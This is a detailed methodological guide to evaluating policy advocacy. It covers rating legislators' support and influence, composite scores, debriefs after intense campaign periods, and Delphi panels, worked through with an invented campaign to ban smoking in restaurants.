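The influence criteria are also written as if everyone on the list were a legislator. But in Coffman and Reed's one example, an unnamed state campaign, advocates rated county superintendents, sheriffs and big-city mayors every year, along with both houses of the legislature. Local officials need their own criteria, since a sheriff, for example, can't chair a legislative committee.

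Leaving governors out of the ratings can be a serious omission. In *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*, Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2013) studied a 2012 Louisiana law that expanded school vouchers statewide. The bill passed the House 60 to 43, but observers widely credited Governor Bobby Jindal as the driving force, and an average of legislators' scores would not have included his influence.

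### How many raters, and how to combine them

Coffman and Reed don't explain their minimum of three to five raters, but it limits how much one unusual rating can shift the average. If one person gives a legislator a 4 and everyone else gives a 1, the average is 2.0 with three raters and 1.6 with five.

Adding raters improves the ratings only if those raters know the legislators. In *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, Ecker and colleagues (2022) found that disagreement among experts mattered more than the number of experts in explaining why expert estimates of parties' positions differed from those of other sources. Evaluators should therefore record both the average rating for each legislator and how much the raters disagree.

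Each rater must give 360 scores to cover a legislature of 120 members. The evaluation consultancy Itad suggests that a small organisation can track about 30 champions. A small campaign might rate only the leadership, the relevant committees and the undecided members, as long as it doesn't present the results as the views of the whole legislature.

Coffman and Reed allow raters either to agree on a score as a group or to score separately and average the results. Discussion lets raters share private information. If one lobbyist knows that a committee chair has promised to help with a smoking ban, the others can correct their scores, whereas in a simple average the lobbyist's better-informed score would count no more than anyone else's. But a group may also defer to the campaign's director, and a consensus score hides any doubts. A good compromise is for raters to score alone, discuss only the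 legislators on whom they differ by two points or more, and then score those legislators again. The evaluator should keep both sets of scores.

### Two composite scores

The brief tells evaluators to compute composite ratings but gives no formula. Two simple ones are the plain mean of the support scores and the influence-weighted mean, in which each legislator counts in proportion to influence:

Plain mean = sum of support ÷ number of legislators

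Influence-weighted mean = sum of (support × influence) ÷ sum of influence

Here is an invented committee of five:

| Legislator | Support | Influence | Support × influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 14 | 24 |

The plain mean is 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2, and the influence-weighted mean is 24 ÷ 14 = 1.71. Both use the same scale of 1 to 4, so the evaluator can compare them directly. The weighted mean is lower because the committee members who most support the smoking ban have the least influence.

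Suppose the campaign now moves C, a powerful opponent, from 1 to 2. The plain mean rises to 2.4 and the weighted mean to 2.0. If the campaign instead moves B from 3 to 4, the plain mean still rises to 2.4, but the weighted mean reaches only 1.86. Any one-point gain raises the plain mean by the same amount, so a campaign can raise it by working on whoever is easiest to persuade. The weighted mean rises more when the gain is among powerful people, who are often harder to reach.

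Whether the plain or the weighted mean is more useful depends on the stage of the campaign. In a floor vote, a newcomer's vote counts as much as a chair's, so the plain mean is the better guide. When a bill is waiting for a hearing, the weighted mean is better, though counting a chair as four newcomers is arbitrary. If the chair can refuse to schedule the hearing, no average describes the situation well.

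Evaluators should not use the products in the last column to score individuals, because A, a champion with no power, and C, a powerful opponent, both get 4.

Publishing the number of legislators at each level of support also helps. Scores of 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1 have the same plain mean as the committee above, but describe a more divided group. Averages also hide individual conversions in a large legislature, since moving one of 120 members up a point raises the plain mean by less than 0.01. Coffman and Reed suggest adding party, district and committee to the data so that the evaluator can calculate composite scores for the groups that matter.

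### Using the confidence scores

Confidence scores are most useful for deciding what to find out next. If C is rated 4 for influence and the raters are only guessing about C's support, someone from the campaign should talk to C's staff before anyone turns to A.

Confidence ratings can also help when combining scores from several raters. Suppose one rater who has dealt with a legislator directly gives a support score of 3 with a confidence of 3, while two others each guess 1 with a confidence of 1. The simple average is 1.67. Weighting each score by its confidence gives (3 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 2.2, which is closer to the informed rater's score. However, weighting can give too much influence to raters who are confident about everything.

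Leaving out every low-confidence score is more dangerous. If the evaluator drops C from the invented committee, the weighted mean rises from 1.71 to 2.0, just as it would if the campaign had moved C up a point. A campaign could appear to gain support merely because its staff had lost touch with an opponent. Keeping C and reporting a range is safer. If C's true score might be 1 or 2, the weighted mean is between 1.71 and 2.0.

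Coffman and Reed use a single confidence score for support and influence together. Separate scores would be better, because a rater can be certain that a policymaker chairs the health committee but have no idea what that person thinks about smoking. Raters should also be warned that policymakers may exaggerate their support in friendly meetings. Direct contact normally earns the highest confidence score, but Coffman and Reed assign the lowest when a policymaker claims to "love the issue" in a small meeting where there is pressure to be positive.

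### Silence, opposition and elections

The lowest support score covers both legislators who oppose the issue and those who have never mentioned it. Suppose C has been attacking the smoking ban in speeches, and the campaign persuades restaurant owners in C's district to drop their objections. If C then stops talking about the ban, the campaign has silenced a powerful opponent, but C's score is still 1 and neither composite changes.

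Adding a score of 0 for opposition fixes this. C then moves from 0 to 1, which raises the plain mean from 2.0 to 2.2 and the weighted mean from 1.43 to 1.71. Healthcare-NOW's *Legislator Scoring System* (2017), a worksheet for campaigners who want a single public health insurer, also separates opposition from neutrality, using a five-point scale. A legislator who has spoken against the policy is hostile (1) and one who is not on record is neutral (2). Higher scores require specific acts, such as co-sponsoring the current bill (4) or promoting the policy on a campaign website (5). But scores based on public acts miss some of the private help that policymaker ratings were meant to capture, and a legislator who quietly works against a bill would count as neutral.

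Advocates may not notice the problem because they are usually more interested in differences among their allies. Political scientists have argued that interest groups' published ratings of members of Congress also bunch opponents near zero and distinguish more finely among allies.

Elections distort the influence scores. Suppose that C and D chair key committees for the majority party, A and B belong to the minority, and an election gives the minority party the majority without unseating any of the five. C and D lose their chairs but keep their committee seats, so their influence falls from 4 to 3. A now meets two criteria instead of one and rises to 2. B becomes a committee chair and rises to 4, while E stays at 3. The weighted mean rises from 1.71 to 32 ÷ 15 = 2.13, although nobody's views on smoking have changed. The campaign would have raised the mean by less if it had increased C's support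 by one point.

The ban's prospects have improved, so the evaluator should report the new figure. The evaluator should also recalculate it with the old influence scores. Here the result is still 1.71, so the whole rise came from a transfer of power rather than persuasion.

Average support can also change because elections replace legislators. Before Louisiana's 2012 session, Jindal's team endorsed reform-minded candidates for the legislature and the state school board, and Whitehurst and colleagues report that 87.3 percent of them won. Average support for vouchers could have risen that year even if no legislator changed their mind. An evaluator can check for this by calculating a separate composite for members who served in both years.

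### Advocates as raters

Advocates know the legislators, but they also have an interest in the scores, because rising support makes their campaign look effective. Evidence on how people rate their own side comes from Consumer Voices for Coverage, through which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded coalitions in 12 states to press for wider health insurance. The research firm Mathematica measured each coalition's capacity for six kinds of advocacy work, such as organising grassroots support, on a scale from 1 to 5 (Strong, Honeycutt and Wooldridge, *Consumer Voices for Coverage*, 2011). Each coalition's lead grantee, the programme's national office and Mathematica's staff all gave scores.

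The national office and Mathematica tended to score the grantees somewhat lower than the grantees scored themselves, according to Foster, Harrington and colleagues (2016), in *Lessons About Evaluating Health-Coverage Advocacy Across Multiple Campaigns and Foundations*. Some grantees also strayed from the instructions, for instance by rating their capacities in relative terms when the scale was absolute. Mathematica averaged the three scores and adjusted them for how capable each grantee was at the start. Averaging only reduces a bias. If a grantee gives itself a 4 and both outsiders give it a 3, the average is still 3.33. When every rater is an advocate, as in Coffman and Reed's design, averaging may not reduce the bias at all.

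This finding applies only partly to policymaker ratings. The grantees were rating their own abilities, whereas advocates rate legislators using definitions based mostly on what the legislators have said or done. That should leave less room for inflated ratings, but the direction of any bias is also harder to predict. An advocate may want the legislature to look hostile when applying for a grant and friendly when the grant ends. Together, those biases would make support appear to rise when it hadn't. A bias that was the same in both years would cancel out of the comparison.

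Whitehurst and colleagues' study is closer to politics, although it concerns the influence of advocacy groups rather than legislators. They sent their survey to 194 legislators and political insiders in Louisiana, asking how much several groups had influenced the voucher law. One of the groups was made up, but respondents gave it an average rating well above the minimum. They also rated real groups more highly if they agreed with them. People rating legislators may make similar errors. They might give an obscure member a 2 for support because it feels safe, when the definition requires a 1, or exaggerate the influence of their allies. If they rate B's influence as 3 instead of 2, the committee's weighted mean rises from 1.71 to 1.8.

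People who work in the capitol would notice an invented legislator, so an evaluator can't copy that method exactly. The evaluator could instead ask the same raters to score support for a comparison issue that the campaign has not worked on. If those scores also rise, either the political climate has changed or the raters have become more generous.

It also helps to ask raters for a dated example behind every support score above 1, and to recruit some raters from outside the campaign, such as statehouse reporters or lobbyists for other causes. The evaluator should report the outsiders' average separately. In the health-coverage evaluations, Foster and colleagues interviewed policymakers on both sides of the issue to balance advocates' accounts of their own effectiveness. Similar interviews could check the scores for a sample of legislators.

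Another option is to score policymakers' recorded acts, which removes most of the need for raters' judgement. Devlin-Foltz and Molinaro present such a scorecard, from the Aspen Institute, in *Champions and "Champion-ness"*. In *Week 45*, Aylward describes how the aid organisation CARE used one to track members of Congress before and after taking them to see its projects abroad. CARE gave more points for organising a helpful hearing than for asking a helpful question at one, and multiplied the points for each act by the number of times the member did it. Much of the information came from public records, which software can now also score. The CARE director in charge still called the system "subjective", because staff had to decide how many points each act was worth.

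CARE also showed one congresswoman's scorecard to her chief of staff, and the congresswoman later co-sponsored a relevant bill. This was good advocacy, but it complicates the evaluation because members who know how they are scored may choose actions that earn points.

### Do expert ratings agree with votes and documents?

The best evidence on the accuracy of such ratings comes from academics' ratings of European political parties. *Crossvalidating data on party positioning on European integration* (Marks, Hooghe and colleagues, 2007) compared ratings by 116 academics with party manifestos, a survey of voters, and parliamentarians' ratings of their own parties. The four sources largely agreed on the positions of 65 parties, and the academics' ratings came closest to what all four had in common. Small and extreme parties were the hardest to place. An error shared by several sources would look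 like agreement, but the comparison still suggests that informed people can judge fairly well where parties stand at a given time.

Expert ratings may be much worse at detecting change than at measuring positions at a given time. In *A Problem with Empirical Studies of Party Policy Shifts*, Adams, Bernardi and colleagues (2018) compared expert ratings, manifestos and voters' ratings over several elections. For parties' positions at a given time, the correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.70 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. For changes in position, no correlation was higher than 0.25. Across 184 shifts on European integration, the highest was 0.08.

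This happens because parties differ greatly from one another but move little between elections, so measurement errors obscure the movement. The same is probably true of most legislators from one year to the next. Suppose real differences in support among legislators have a variance of 1 and rating errors have a variance of 0.25. Then 80 percent of the variance in one year's scores is real. If real changes over the following year have a variance of 0.1 and each year's errors are independent, the two years' errors together add a variance of 0.5 to the change scores. Only 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 percent, of the variance in those scores is real.

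Adams and colleagues point out that a measure that is wrong in the same way every time can still detect change accurately. This is a strong reason to keep the same raters and definitions from year to year when rating policymakers. They also suggest comparing policymakers' positions over longer periods, to allow time for real changes to build up.

Ratings may also lag behind events. In *Left–Right Placements of Parties*, Ennser-Jedenastik, Jenny and Müller note that expert surveys tend to be imprecise about timing because experts draw on past information. A legislator who quietly stopped supporting the smoking ban last month may keep a rating of 4 for another year, particularly because the definition of a 4 mentions a well-known reputation.

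Votes are also inconclusive evidence of a policymaker's support. *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress* (Tausanovitch and Warshaw, 2017) examines several newer measures of where candidates for Congress stand, which can disagree with voting records. Peter King's votes, for example, placed him among the most liberal Republicans in Congress, while survey respondents placed him in the more conservative half of his party. A vote reflects party discipline and bargaining as well as belief, so when a rating and a vote conflict, the evaluator should find out why before deciding which to trust.

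For these reasons, ratings are more reliable for deciding whom to approach now than for showing that support rose by 0.2 points in a year. A small rise is more believable if the raters can name the legislators whose support increased and describe what each one did.

### What ratings show about salience and framing

In *Measuring Political Will*, Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett describe political will as a combination of an opinion, the intensity of that opinion and the salience of the issue. The support scale covers opinion and some of its intensity, but gives only indirect evidence of salience. A legislator who moves from 2 to 3 has started to spend time on the issue, which suggests that it has become more important to them. But an opponent who thinks about smoking bans all day and a colleague who has never heard of them both score 1. Marks and colleagues found a similar separation between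 salience and opinion in manifestos, where the amount a party wrote about Europe was only weakly related to whether it favoured integration.

An evaluator who wants to measure salience should therefore add a separate scale. LFA Group's *Advocacy Evaluation Mini-Toolkit* (2013) has one that runs from 1 (the target audience doesn't perceive the problem) to 7 (a large majority does, and many of them belong to key constituencies). This measures awareness across a whole group, and people can be aware of a problem without giving it any priority. Raters could instead record whether each legislator ignores the issue, discusses it when asked, raises it without prompting, or treats it as a top priority. Opponents could also score highly on this scale.

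Ratings show almost nothing about how legislators frame an issue. One legislator may score 3 because they want to protect waiters from smoke, and another because they want to cut the state's medical bills. If the first legislator switched to the second's argument, the score would still be 3. Raters can note the main argument each legislator uses, ideally with a quotation, but the evaluator would then have to analyse those notes separately, as with bellwether interview answers.

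## Debriefing advocates after an intense period

Advocates often know which argument a legislator responded to and what the legislator said about it in private. Ratings mostly leave out these details, but an evaluator can use an intense-period debrief to record them before the advocates forget.

Coffman and Reed liken the debrief to an after-action review, in which a team discusses what happened during a task and why. The US Army appears to have developed these reviews in the 1970s (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2019, *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security*). Aid agencies and public health bodies later adopted them, and have written more about how to run them than advocacy evaluators have.

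### The immigration campaign of 2006

The Coalition for Comprehensive Immigration Reform formed in 2004 to press for a federal law that included a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. It brought together immigrant and religious groups, labour organisations and policy leaders in Washington. Innovation Network evaluated its work with support from the foundation The Atlantic Philanthropies. Jennifer Bagnell Stuart of Innovation Network described the experience in Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluations to Watch* (2007).

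The evaluators had planned to use interviews, surveys, documents and notes from strategy meetings. To avoid burdening the coalition's leaders, they relied heavily on information they could collect themselves, such as media coverage, polls and the progress of legislation. In spring 2006, a bipartisan compromise in the Senate created a legislative opportunity lasting three to six months. Hundreds of thousands of immigrants and their supporters demonstrated in cities across the country, and newly prominent groups competed to lead the movement.

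The evaluators sat in on meetings and conference calls and read hundreds of emails, but Bagnell Stuart says interviewing the leaders during those weeks would have been "unthinkable". Afterwards, everyone in the campaign was burnt out. The evaluators still lacked the different participants' accounts of what had happened, especially of their dealings with policymakers and their staff, so they designed the debrief to collect them.

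### Preparing before the rush

A debrief needs preparation, because nobody will want to discuss evaluation procedures during a legislative fight. Innovation Network worked with a small advisory group from the campaign to anticipate intense periods and decide how to identify them. In the invented campaign to ban smoking in restaurants, such a group might agree to hold a debrief whenever a committee schedules a hearing on the ban, the governor takes a public position, or the campaign's staff spend most of two weeks on a single event. A campaign on AI policy might also hold one after a serious incident involving an AI system.

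Agreeing on these triggers in advance also stops the campaign from reviewing only its successes. If the advisory group waits to see how events turn out, it may find time to discuss a hearing that went well but not one the chair cancelled. Stoto and colleagues recommend learning from good outcomes, bad ones and near misses. They cite a study of Israeli soldiers on a navigation course, in which those who reviewed both successes and failures each day benefited more than those who reviewed only failures.

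Bagnell Stuart advises having an evaluator on standby, since nobody can predict the timing of events. The contract should therefore set aside some days without fixing their dates. The evaluator can use some of those days during the intense period to collect agendas, emails and news reports. Advocates can help by keeping brief notes. LFA Group suggests that every one or two days they record what they did, what happened and what worked, because these details are hard to reconstruct months later.

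The evaluator also needs to choose participants. Bagnell Stuart describes advocates as working in concentric circles around decision makers, and considers the debrief particularly useful for hearing from the "inner circle" about events behind the scenes. In the smoking campaign, the inner circle might be two lobbyists and the director, who negotiated with the committee chair. The outer circles might include a nurses' association and local volunteers. The lobbyists can report what the chair said, but the evaluator has to ask the volunteers whether the new strategy reached them. Including someone who opposed the strategy also helps, because that person is more likely to remember its drawbacks.

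### The protocol and its timing

*A Handbook of Data Collection Tools* reproduces Innovation Network's protocol, which has four main questions:

1. **What was the context?** The interviewer asks what triggered the period, whether it was connected to a legislative opportunity, and what the political situation and public mood were.
2. **How did the organisation respond?** This covers who set the strategy, how they communicated it to the wider field, and what leaders and field organisations did. The interviewer asks for concrete examples.
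3. **What worked well, and what could have gone better?** The interviewer asks about both the strategy and how well people carried it out.
4. **What was the outcome, and was it a victory or a defeat?** The interviewer also asks about new opportunities and lessons for future strategy.

Many legislative fights are too complicated to classify as a victory or a defeat. If a committee approves a smoking ban that exempts bars, a health charity and a restaurant workers' union may disagree about whether they won. In LFA Group's version, evaluators ask separately about the outcomes advocates achieved and those they had hoped for but missed. This is better, although advocates may revise their hopes once they know the result. The evaluator should write down the campaign's aims when the intense period starts and later compare the advocates' answers with them.

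The protocol also needs extra questions if the evaluation is about salience or framing. Apart from a probe about the public mood, it mostly covers the organisation's own conduct. Useful additions would be:

- Which argument did you use with each official, and why did you choose it?
- What did the official reply, as close to the actual words as you can remember?
- Who asked for the meeting?
- When did you first hear an official describe the issue in this way, and who else was already using that language?

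The developers recommend holding the debrief "shortly after" the intense period but don't give a number of days. For public health emergencies, Stoto and colleagues recommend an immediate debrief to record facts and impressions, then deeper analysis over the next few months, once people have had time to reflect and calm down. They base this advice mainly on experience and professional consensus. The same two-stage approach suits advocacy. A half-hour conversation within about two weeks can establish what happened, and a longer discussion of strategy can wait until people have rested.

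The debrief will probably be late unless it has a date in the calendar. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends holding an after-action review within three months of the end of an emergency. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* examined 23 WHO-supported reviews from 2016 to 2019 for which the emergency's end date was available. The median delay was 125 days, and the longest was 399. After a 399-day delay, an advocate would be recalling a legislative session when the next one had already begun.

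If the intense period lasts for months, as it did in 2006, the evaluator should hold a short debrief at the end of each stage. If an advocate describes a committee hearing before the final vote has taken place, the result of that vote cannot influence the account.

### Writing a dated sequence of events

The debrief should mainly produce a dated timeline of events, because an argument cannot have changed a legislator's language if the language changed before advocates made the argument. In WHO's *Facilitators’ manual for Key Informant Interview AAR* (2019), a guide to after-action reviews based on individual interviews, the team gathers documents and drafts a timeline before interviewing anyone. Interviewees can then correct the draft and add private events, which is easier than recalling two months without one.

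Documents remain useful during the discussion. *After action review of the response to an outbreak of Lassa fever* describes how reviewers in Sierra Leone consulted technical reports and minutes of coordination meetings to establish how events had unfolded. For the smoking campaign, the equivalents would be calendars, emails, hearing transcripts and drafts of the bill. Each entry in the timeline should give the date, who was present, what happened and the source. The evaluator should mark entries that rest on one person's memory.

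A full sequence may have 60 entries, most of them unimportant. Stoto and colleagues suggest concentrating on "critical junctures", the points at which events took a different course. They describe a study of how health authorities recognised the 2009 influenza pandemic. The researchers built a timeline from scientific papers, news reports, websites and interviews, but examined only two junctures in depth. In the smoking campaign, a juncture might be the week when the chair agreed to a hearing. The evaluator would then ask everyone involved about that week in detail.

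### Group or individual debriefs

Innovation Network first intended the debrief to be a focus group, but found in 2006 that this was not always the best choice. In the spring, the coalition was on the offensive, supporting the Senate's Hagel-Martinez compromise. Its members were divided and uncomfortable with each other, so the evaluators concluded that individual interviews would produce better and more candid information. By late summer, the House and Senate were deadlocked over their bills and the coalition was on the defensive. Its members were more united, so a group discussion was likely to be comfortable and informative.

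This pattern makes sense because supporting a compromise forces a coalition to decide what it will give up, whereas its members can oppose a bad bill for different reasons. But the evidence comes from one coalition in one year, and the evaluators did not debrief the same people both ways. Defensive coalitions can also split, for example over whether to accept a weaker ban to avoid losing everything. The evaluator should therefore ask how divided the coalition is rather than infer this from its strategy. It is best to ask several members in private, because the leaders may be the last to hear about discontent.

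As with ratings, a group can pool what its members know, but their accounts are then no longer independent. After a lobbyist tells the group that the chair "loved" the lung cancer figures, others may repeat this as if they had seen it themselves. If five people agree after a group discussion, that is much weaker evidence than if each had given the same account separately.

Group debriefs also take more of the advocates' time than they seem to. A 90-minute meeting of ten people uses 15 hours of their time, while ten 45-minute interviews use seven and a half. The evaluator, however, spends only an hour and a half in the meeting, compared with seven and a half hours on the interviews. Long agendas take up even more of the advocates' time. In a sample agenda from Mathematica for reviewing a response to COVID-19, participants spend two hours and 15 minutes on introductions, objectives, breaks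 and what was supposed to happen before they discuss what actually happened, which is probably longer than exhausted advocates would sit through.

It often works best to interview the inner circle individually to establish the sequence of events, then bring a wider group together to discuss what to do differently. WHO's interview-based format similarly ends with a meeting where participants discuss the findings and try to reach consensus. An evaluator of advocacy should be more wary of consensus and record any disagreements about what happened. WHO's *Facilitators’ manual for Debrief AAR* (2019), which covers the group format, focuses the discussion on what happened and why, rather than on who did it. That should help people admit mistakes, but an evaluator studying influence needs to know who spoke to whom, which is another reason to interview people individually.

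WHO also tells reviewers to promise confidentiality and not to attribute statements to individuals. Advocacy evaluators should extend this promise to the officials advocates quote, since a legislator who learns that a private remark is in a foundation's report may stop confiding in the campaign. The evaluator can keep the detailed sequence and give the funder a version without names. Advocates may also be franker about failures if they know their funder will not read the full account.

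### What debriefs add on salience and framing

Debriefs can show how an argument spread. A lobbyist might report telling Democrats about the danger to waiters and Republicans about the cost of treating lung disease, then hearing a Republican bring up the danger to waiters unprompted. Debriefs can also date a change in language to a particular week, whereas bellwether interviews held two years apart can show only that it happened between them.

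Officials' actions are often better evidence of an issue's salience than their statements. If the campaign used to request every meeting and legislators' aides now call to ask for figures, the issue has probably become a higher priority for those legislators.

Advocates mostly see the officials who agree to meet them, they don't attend their opponents' meetings, and they are judging their own work. LFA Group suggests that advocates ask themselves what the world would look like without their campaign. This is a good question for a strategy meeting, but advocates are badly placed to answer it, and an evaluator should not treat their answer as a finding. Unconnected bellwethers can provide an outside check on whether a new argument has spread beyond the people the campaign talks to.

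The evidence that debriefs help teams improve is stronger than the evidence that they produce accurate accounts. A team can improve by discussing its work even if it is wrong about why it won. Stoto and colleagues cite Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's review of 46 studies, which found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25 percent on average compared with a control group. Those studies measured performance in settings such as simulators and games.

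### Turning a claim into statements to check

Suppose a lobbyist for the smoking ban gives this account in a debrief in late April:

> Our briefing on 10 March won over the whole committee. They stopped going on about restaurant owners and started talking about the workers. The chair told me privately that the bill would get a vote.

The evaluator splits this into five claims and checks them against local newspapers, the lobbyist's notes and transcripts of the nine-member committee's hearings on 12 February and 16 April.

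| Claim | Statement to check | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole committee came over | More members backed the ban in April than in February | Three in February, four in April |
| They started talking about workers | More members mentioned workers' health in April | Two in February, six in April |
| They stopped talking about owners | Fewer members mentioned restaurants' lost trade in April | Seven in February, six in April |
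| The briefing caused the change | Members began mentioning workers' health only after 10 March | Of the four who were new to the argument, two had used it in local newspapers by 8 March |
| The chair promised a vote | The chair made a clear commitment | The lobbyist's note from that evening has the chair agreeing to "look at the calendar" |

The lobbyist was right that the committee's language had changed, but the committee had added an argument without dropping the old one, and support had barely moved. The briefing cannot have introduced the argument to the two members who were using it before 10 March. It might have influenced the other two, but so might a letter that a restaurant workers' union sent to the whole committee on 3 March. The evaluator's next step is to ask these other two members or their aides where they first heard the argument.

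The hearings provide no evidence of salience, because everyone at a hearing on smoking talks about smoking. That evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as whether members raised the ban in speeches on other subjects.

The lobbyist may not have been dishonest. People remember an event they organised more vividly than a letter someone else sent, and after six weeks of hoping for a promise, a person can easily remember "look at the calendar" as one. The evaluator should show the lobbyist the results, partly because there may be an explanation, such as a later conversation with the chair that nobody wrote down.

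### What advocates use in practice

Gardner, Williams and Hoechstetter, in *Amplifying nonprofit voices* (2023), surveyed advocates at US nonprofit organisations about how they evaluate their work. Lack of time was the most common barrier to evaluation, named by 84 percent of participants. When Hoechstetter announced the project in *How to build advocates' evaluation capacity*, she had suspected that evaluators' jargon might be one of the greatest barriers. Her *An Advocate's Takeaways on Advocacy Evaluation Practices and Needs* reports that advocates used after-action reviews more often than any other method and found them the most useful. She notes that these reviews need little preparation and that discussing recent events comes naturally to most people.

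Hoechstetter's summary doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate, so it is unclear how far the percentages apply to other nonprofits. Advocates with the least time may also have been the least likely to answer the survey. The finding covers after-action reviews in general, which may be much less structured than Innovation Network's protocol. Still, the finding suggests that many advocates would accept a debrief more readily than other kinds of evaluation. Max Bell Foundation's *Evaluating Advocacy for Developing, Adopting, and Implementing Public Policy* (2024) recommends both methods and gives each a complexity score of 1 out of 3.

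Finding someone independent to run the debrief may be harder. Coffman and Reed assign the task to an external evaluator, but in the survey only 17 percent of the organisations that evaluated their advocacy used one, and 10 percent had an evaluator on staff. About two-thirds relied on staff who also had other duties. These organisations could ask a colleague from outside the campaign to lead the discussion, or trade facilitators with another nonprofit. If the campaign's director has to lead it, the dated sequence matters even more, because anyone can later check it against the documents.

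## Running a Delphi panel

A Delphi panel pools the judgements of informed people through anonymous rounds of questions, without bringing them together. An evaluator can use one at the end of a legislative year, when these people may disagree about what happened. In the smoking campaign, the director might think legislators now take the ban seriously, while a statehouse reporter thinks only the health committee does and a restaurant lobbyist thinks interest peaked in March and faded.

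The fullest practical guide is *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* by Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), whose team had run more than 40 Delphi studies. They recommend the method for questions about the future on which expert opinion is the only evidence, and for finding where a diverse group agrees and disagrees. They advise against it when good evidence already exists, and warn that it may not suit studies of people's attitudes to past events.

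That warning matters here because an evaluator who asks how much an issue's standing with legislators changed this year is asking about the past. A panel is easier to justify if its members estimate what legislators did, much of it in private, than if they report how they feel about it. The evaluator can also ask for a forecast, such as how likely the state is to adopt a ban within three years. A panel is unnecessary if hearing transcripts already answer the question.

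Most experience with Delphi comes from other fields. In *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, Khodyakov (2023) reports finding about 20,000 articles that used or discussed it, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals. Evaluators who use a panel to judge an advocacy outcome are therefore extrapolating from questions like which treatment suits which patient.

### Four features and the faults they address

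RAND's researchers designed Delphi to keep the advantages of a group while avoiding the faults of committees. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) lists many of these faults, and the table matches them to the method's four defining features.

| Feature | What happens | Fault of ordinary committees |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Panellists don't know who gave which answer | People defer to senior or dogmatic members and keep unpopular views to themselves |
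| Repeated rounds | Everyone answers the same questions at least twice | A committee often decides once, before members have had time to reconsider |
| Controlled feedback | The organisers send each panellist a summary of the ratings and reasons, with that person's own earlier answers | Members discuss what they all know already, and some play political games |
| Statistical summary | The organisers calculate the group's answer and its spread, usually counting everyone equally | The loudest members shape the conclusion, and a wish for unity hides dissent |

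These remedies are only partial. In a state capital, a comment that begins "As I told the chair in March" identifies its writer, so the evaluator needs to edit comments before circulating them. Panellists also often want to know whose reasons they are reading, which complete anonymity prevents. Khodyakov describes a compromise in which panellists see each other's professional roles but not names.

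Panellists still face pressure to conform, because the group's median shows them what the majority thinks. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from research in social psychology that some of this pressure remains. They add that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise, which is a reason to circulate the arguments for each rating without stating how confident each panellist was.

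### Choosing the panel

Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's creators, thought "extreme specialists" might make poor panellists and preferred people with a broader view. In the smoking study, a scholar who knows every state's tobacco laws may not know much about what this legislature discussed. A panel of 30 could have five people from each of six groups: legislative staff, former legislators, statehouse reporters, lobbyists for unrelated causes, supporters of the ban and opponents of it. The evaluator's team should not be on the panel.

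Evaluators have a reason to conceal the topic in bellwether interviews but not in a Delphi panel, where the first statement will reveal it. They can tell participants from the start who is paying for the study and what it is for, as Khodyakov and colleagues' guidance on consent requires.

It is not rare for half or more of the panellists to drop out, so the evaluator should recruit more people than the study needs and keep track of who leaves. Suppose ten supporters of the ban all rate a statement 7 on a scale of 1 to 9, and ten opponents all rate it 4. The median is 5.5. If five opponents then drop out, the median rises to 7 even though no one has changed their mind.

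There is little evidence on the best size for a Delphi panel. Panels that meet in person usually have 9 to 18 members, and online panels with a discussion board have 40 to 60. Bolger and colleagues found only two studies that directly compared Delphi groups of different sizes. In one, larger groups were slightly less accurate but more confident, though no condition had more than seven observations. The other tested a single group of each size.

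A useful precaution is to split the recruits at random into two panels that follow the same procedure. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend this because critics have found Delphi results hard to reproduce. If one panel of 15 rates the change in legislators' attention at 7 and the other rates it at 5, the evaluator learns that the rating depends heavily on who is on the panel.

### Writing statements that people can rate

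A question like "Did the campaign put smoking on the agenda?" makes a poor Delphi statement because it combines a shift with its cause. A panellist who believes a smoking ban rose on the agenda because a neighbouring state passed one cannot answer accurately. The evaluator should ask about the shift first and deal with the campaign's contribution separately.

A convenient scale comes from ROMPER, a procedure that RAND researchers developed for rating opioid policies. As Grant and Smart (2024) explain in *ROMPER*, their panellists judged each policy's effect on an outcome from 1 to 9, where 5 meant no effect, lower scores meant a reduction and higher scores an increase. For the smoking study, 1 could mean that something fell greatly between January and December, 5 that it did not change and 9 that it rose greatly. Panellists might rate these five items:

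| Item | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attention that health committee members gave to a restaurant smoking ban | Salience among the legislators responsible for the issue |
| Attention that other legislators gave to a ban | Salience in the rest of the legislature |
| How often legislators described smoke as a danger to waiters | The campaign's framing |
| How often legislators described a ban as a threat to restaurants | The opponents' framing |
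| Attention that legislators gave to rental housing | A comparison issue |

Asking the same question about every item lets the evaluator compare the answers and saves panellists from switching between scales. The instructions should define the scores, since one panellist may use "rose greatly" for a change that another would describe as "rose a little". A 7, for example, might mean that several members who had never raised the ban now do so without prompting.

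They should also explain that a high score is not always good for the campaign, as with the fourth item. Grant and Smart likewise used high scores for increases in both good and bad outcomes, because people who tested the questionnaire preferred this. Even so, one panellist reported misreading a question about non-fatal overdoses and at first answering it wrongly.

Khodyakov and colleagues advise against offering "I do not know" as an answer. They argue that panellists are experts, the questions often have no right answer, and people can revise a best guess later. This argument is less persuasive when the question is what legislators did, because that has an answer even if nobody can observe all of it. A reporter who covers only the Senate and must guess about the House will probably choose 5, and the evaluator will mistake the reporter's ignorance for evidence of no change. It seems safer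 to let panellists skip an item, which the guidance mentions as an alternative, and to report how many rated each one.

### Supplying a common evidence file

Before the first round, every panellist should receive the same short summary of the known facts. Otherwise, they may be rating different events. Several ROMPER panellists said they would have liked a summary of existing research, and one complained that others had "extrapolated a lot from weak literature that supported their biases".

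For the smoking study, the file might list bills, hearings, public statements by legislative leaders and major news events, with dates. It should cover rental housing as thoroughly as smoking, because ten pages on one and a paragraph on the other would suggest to panelists which issue had risen.

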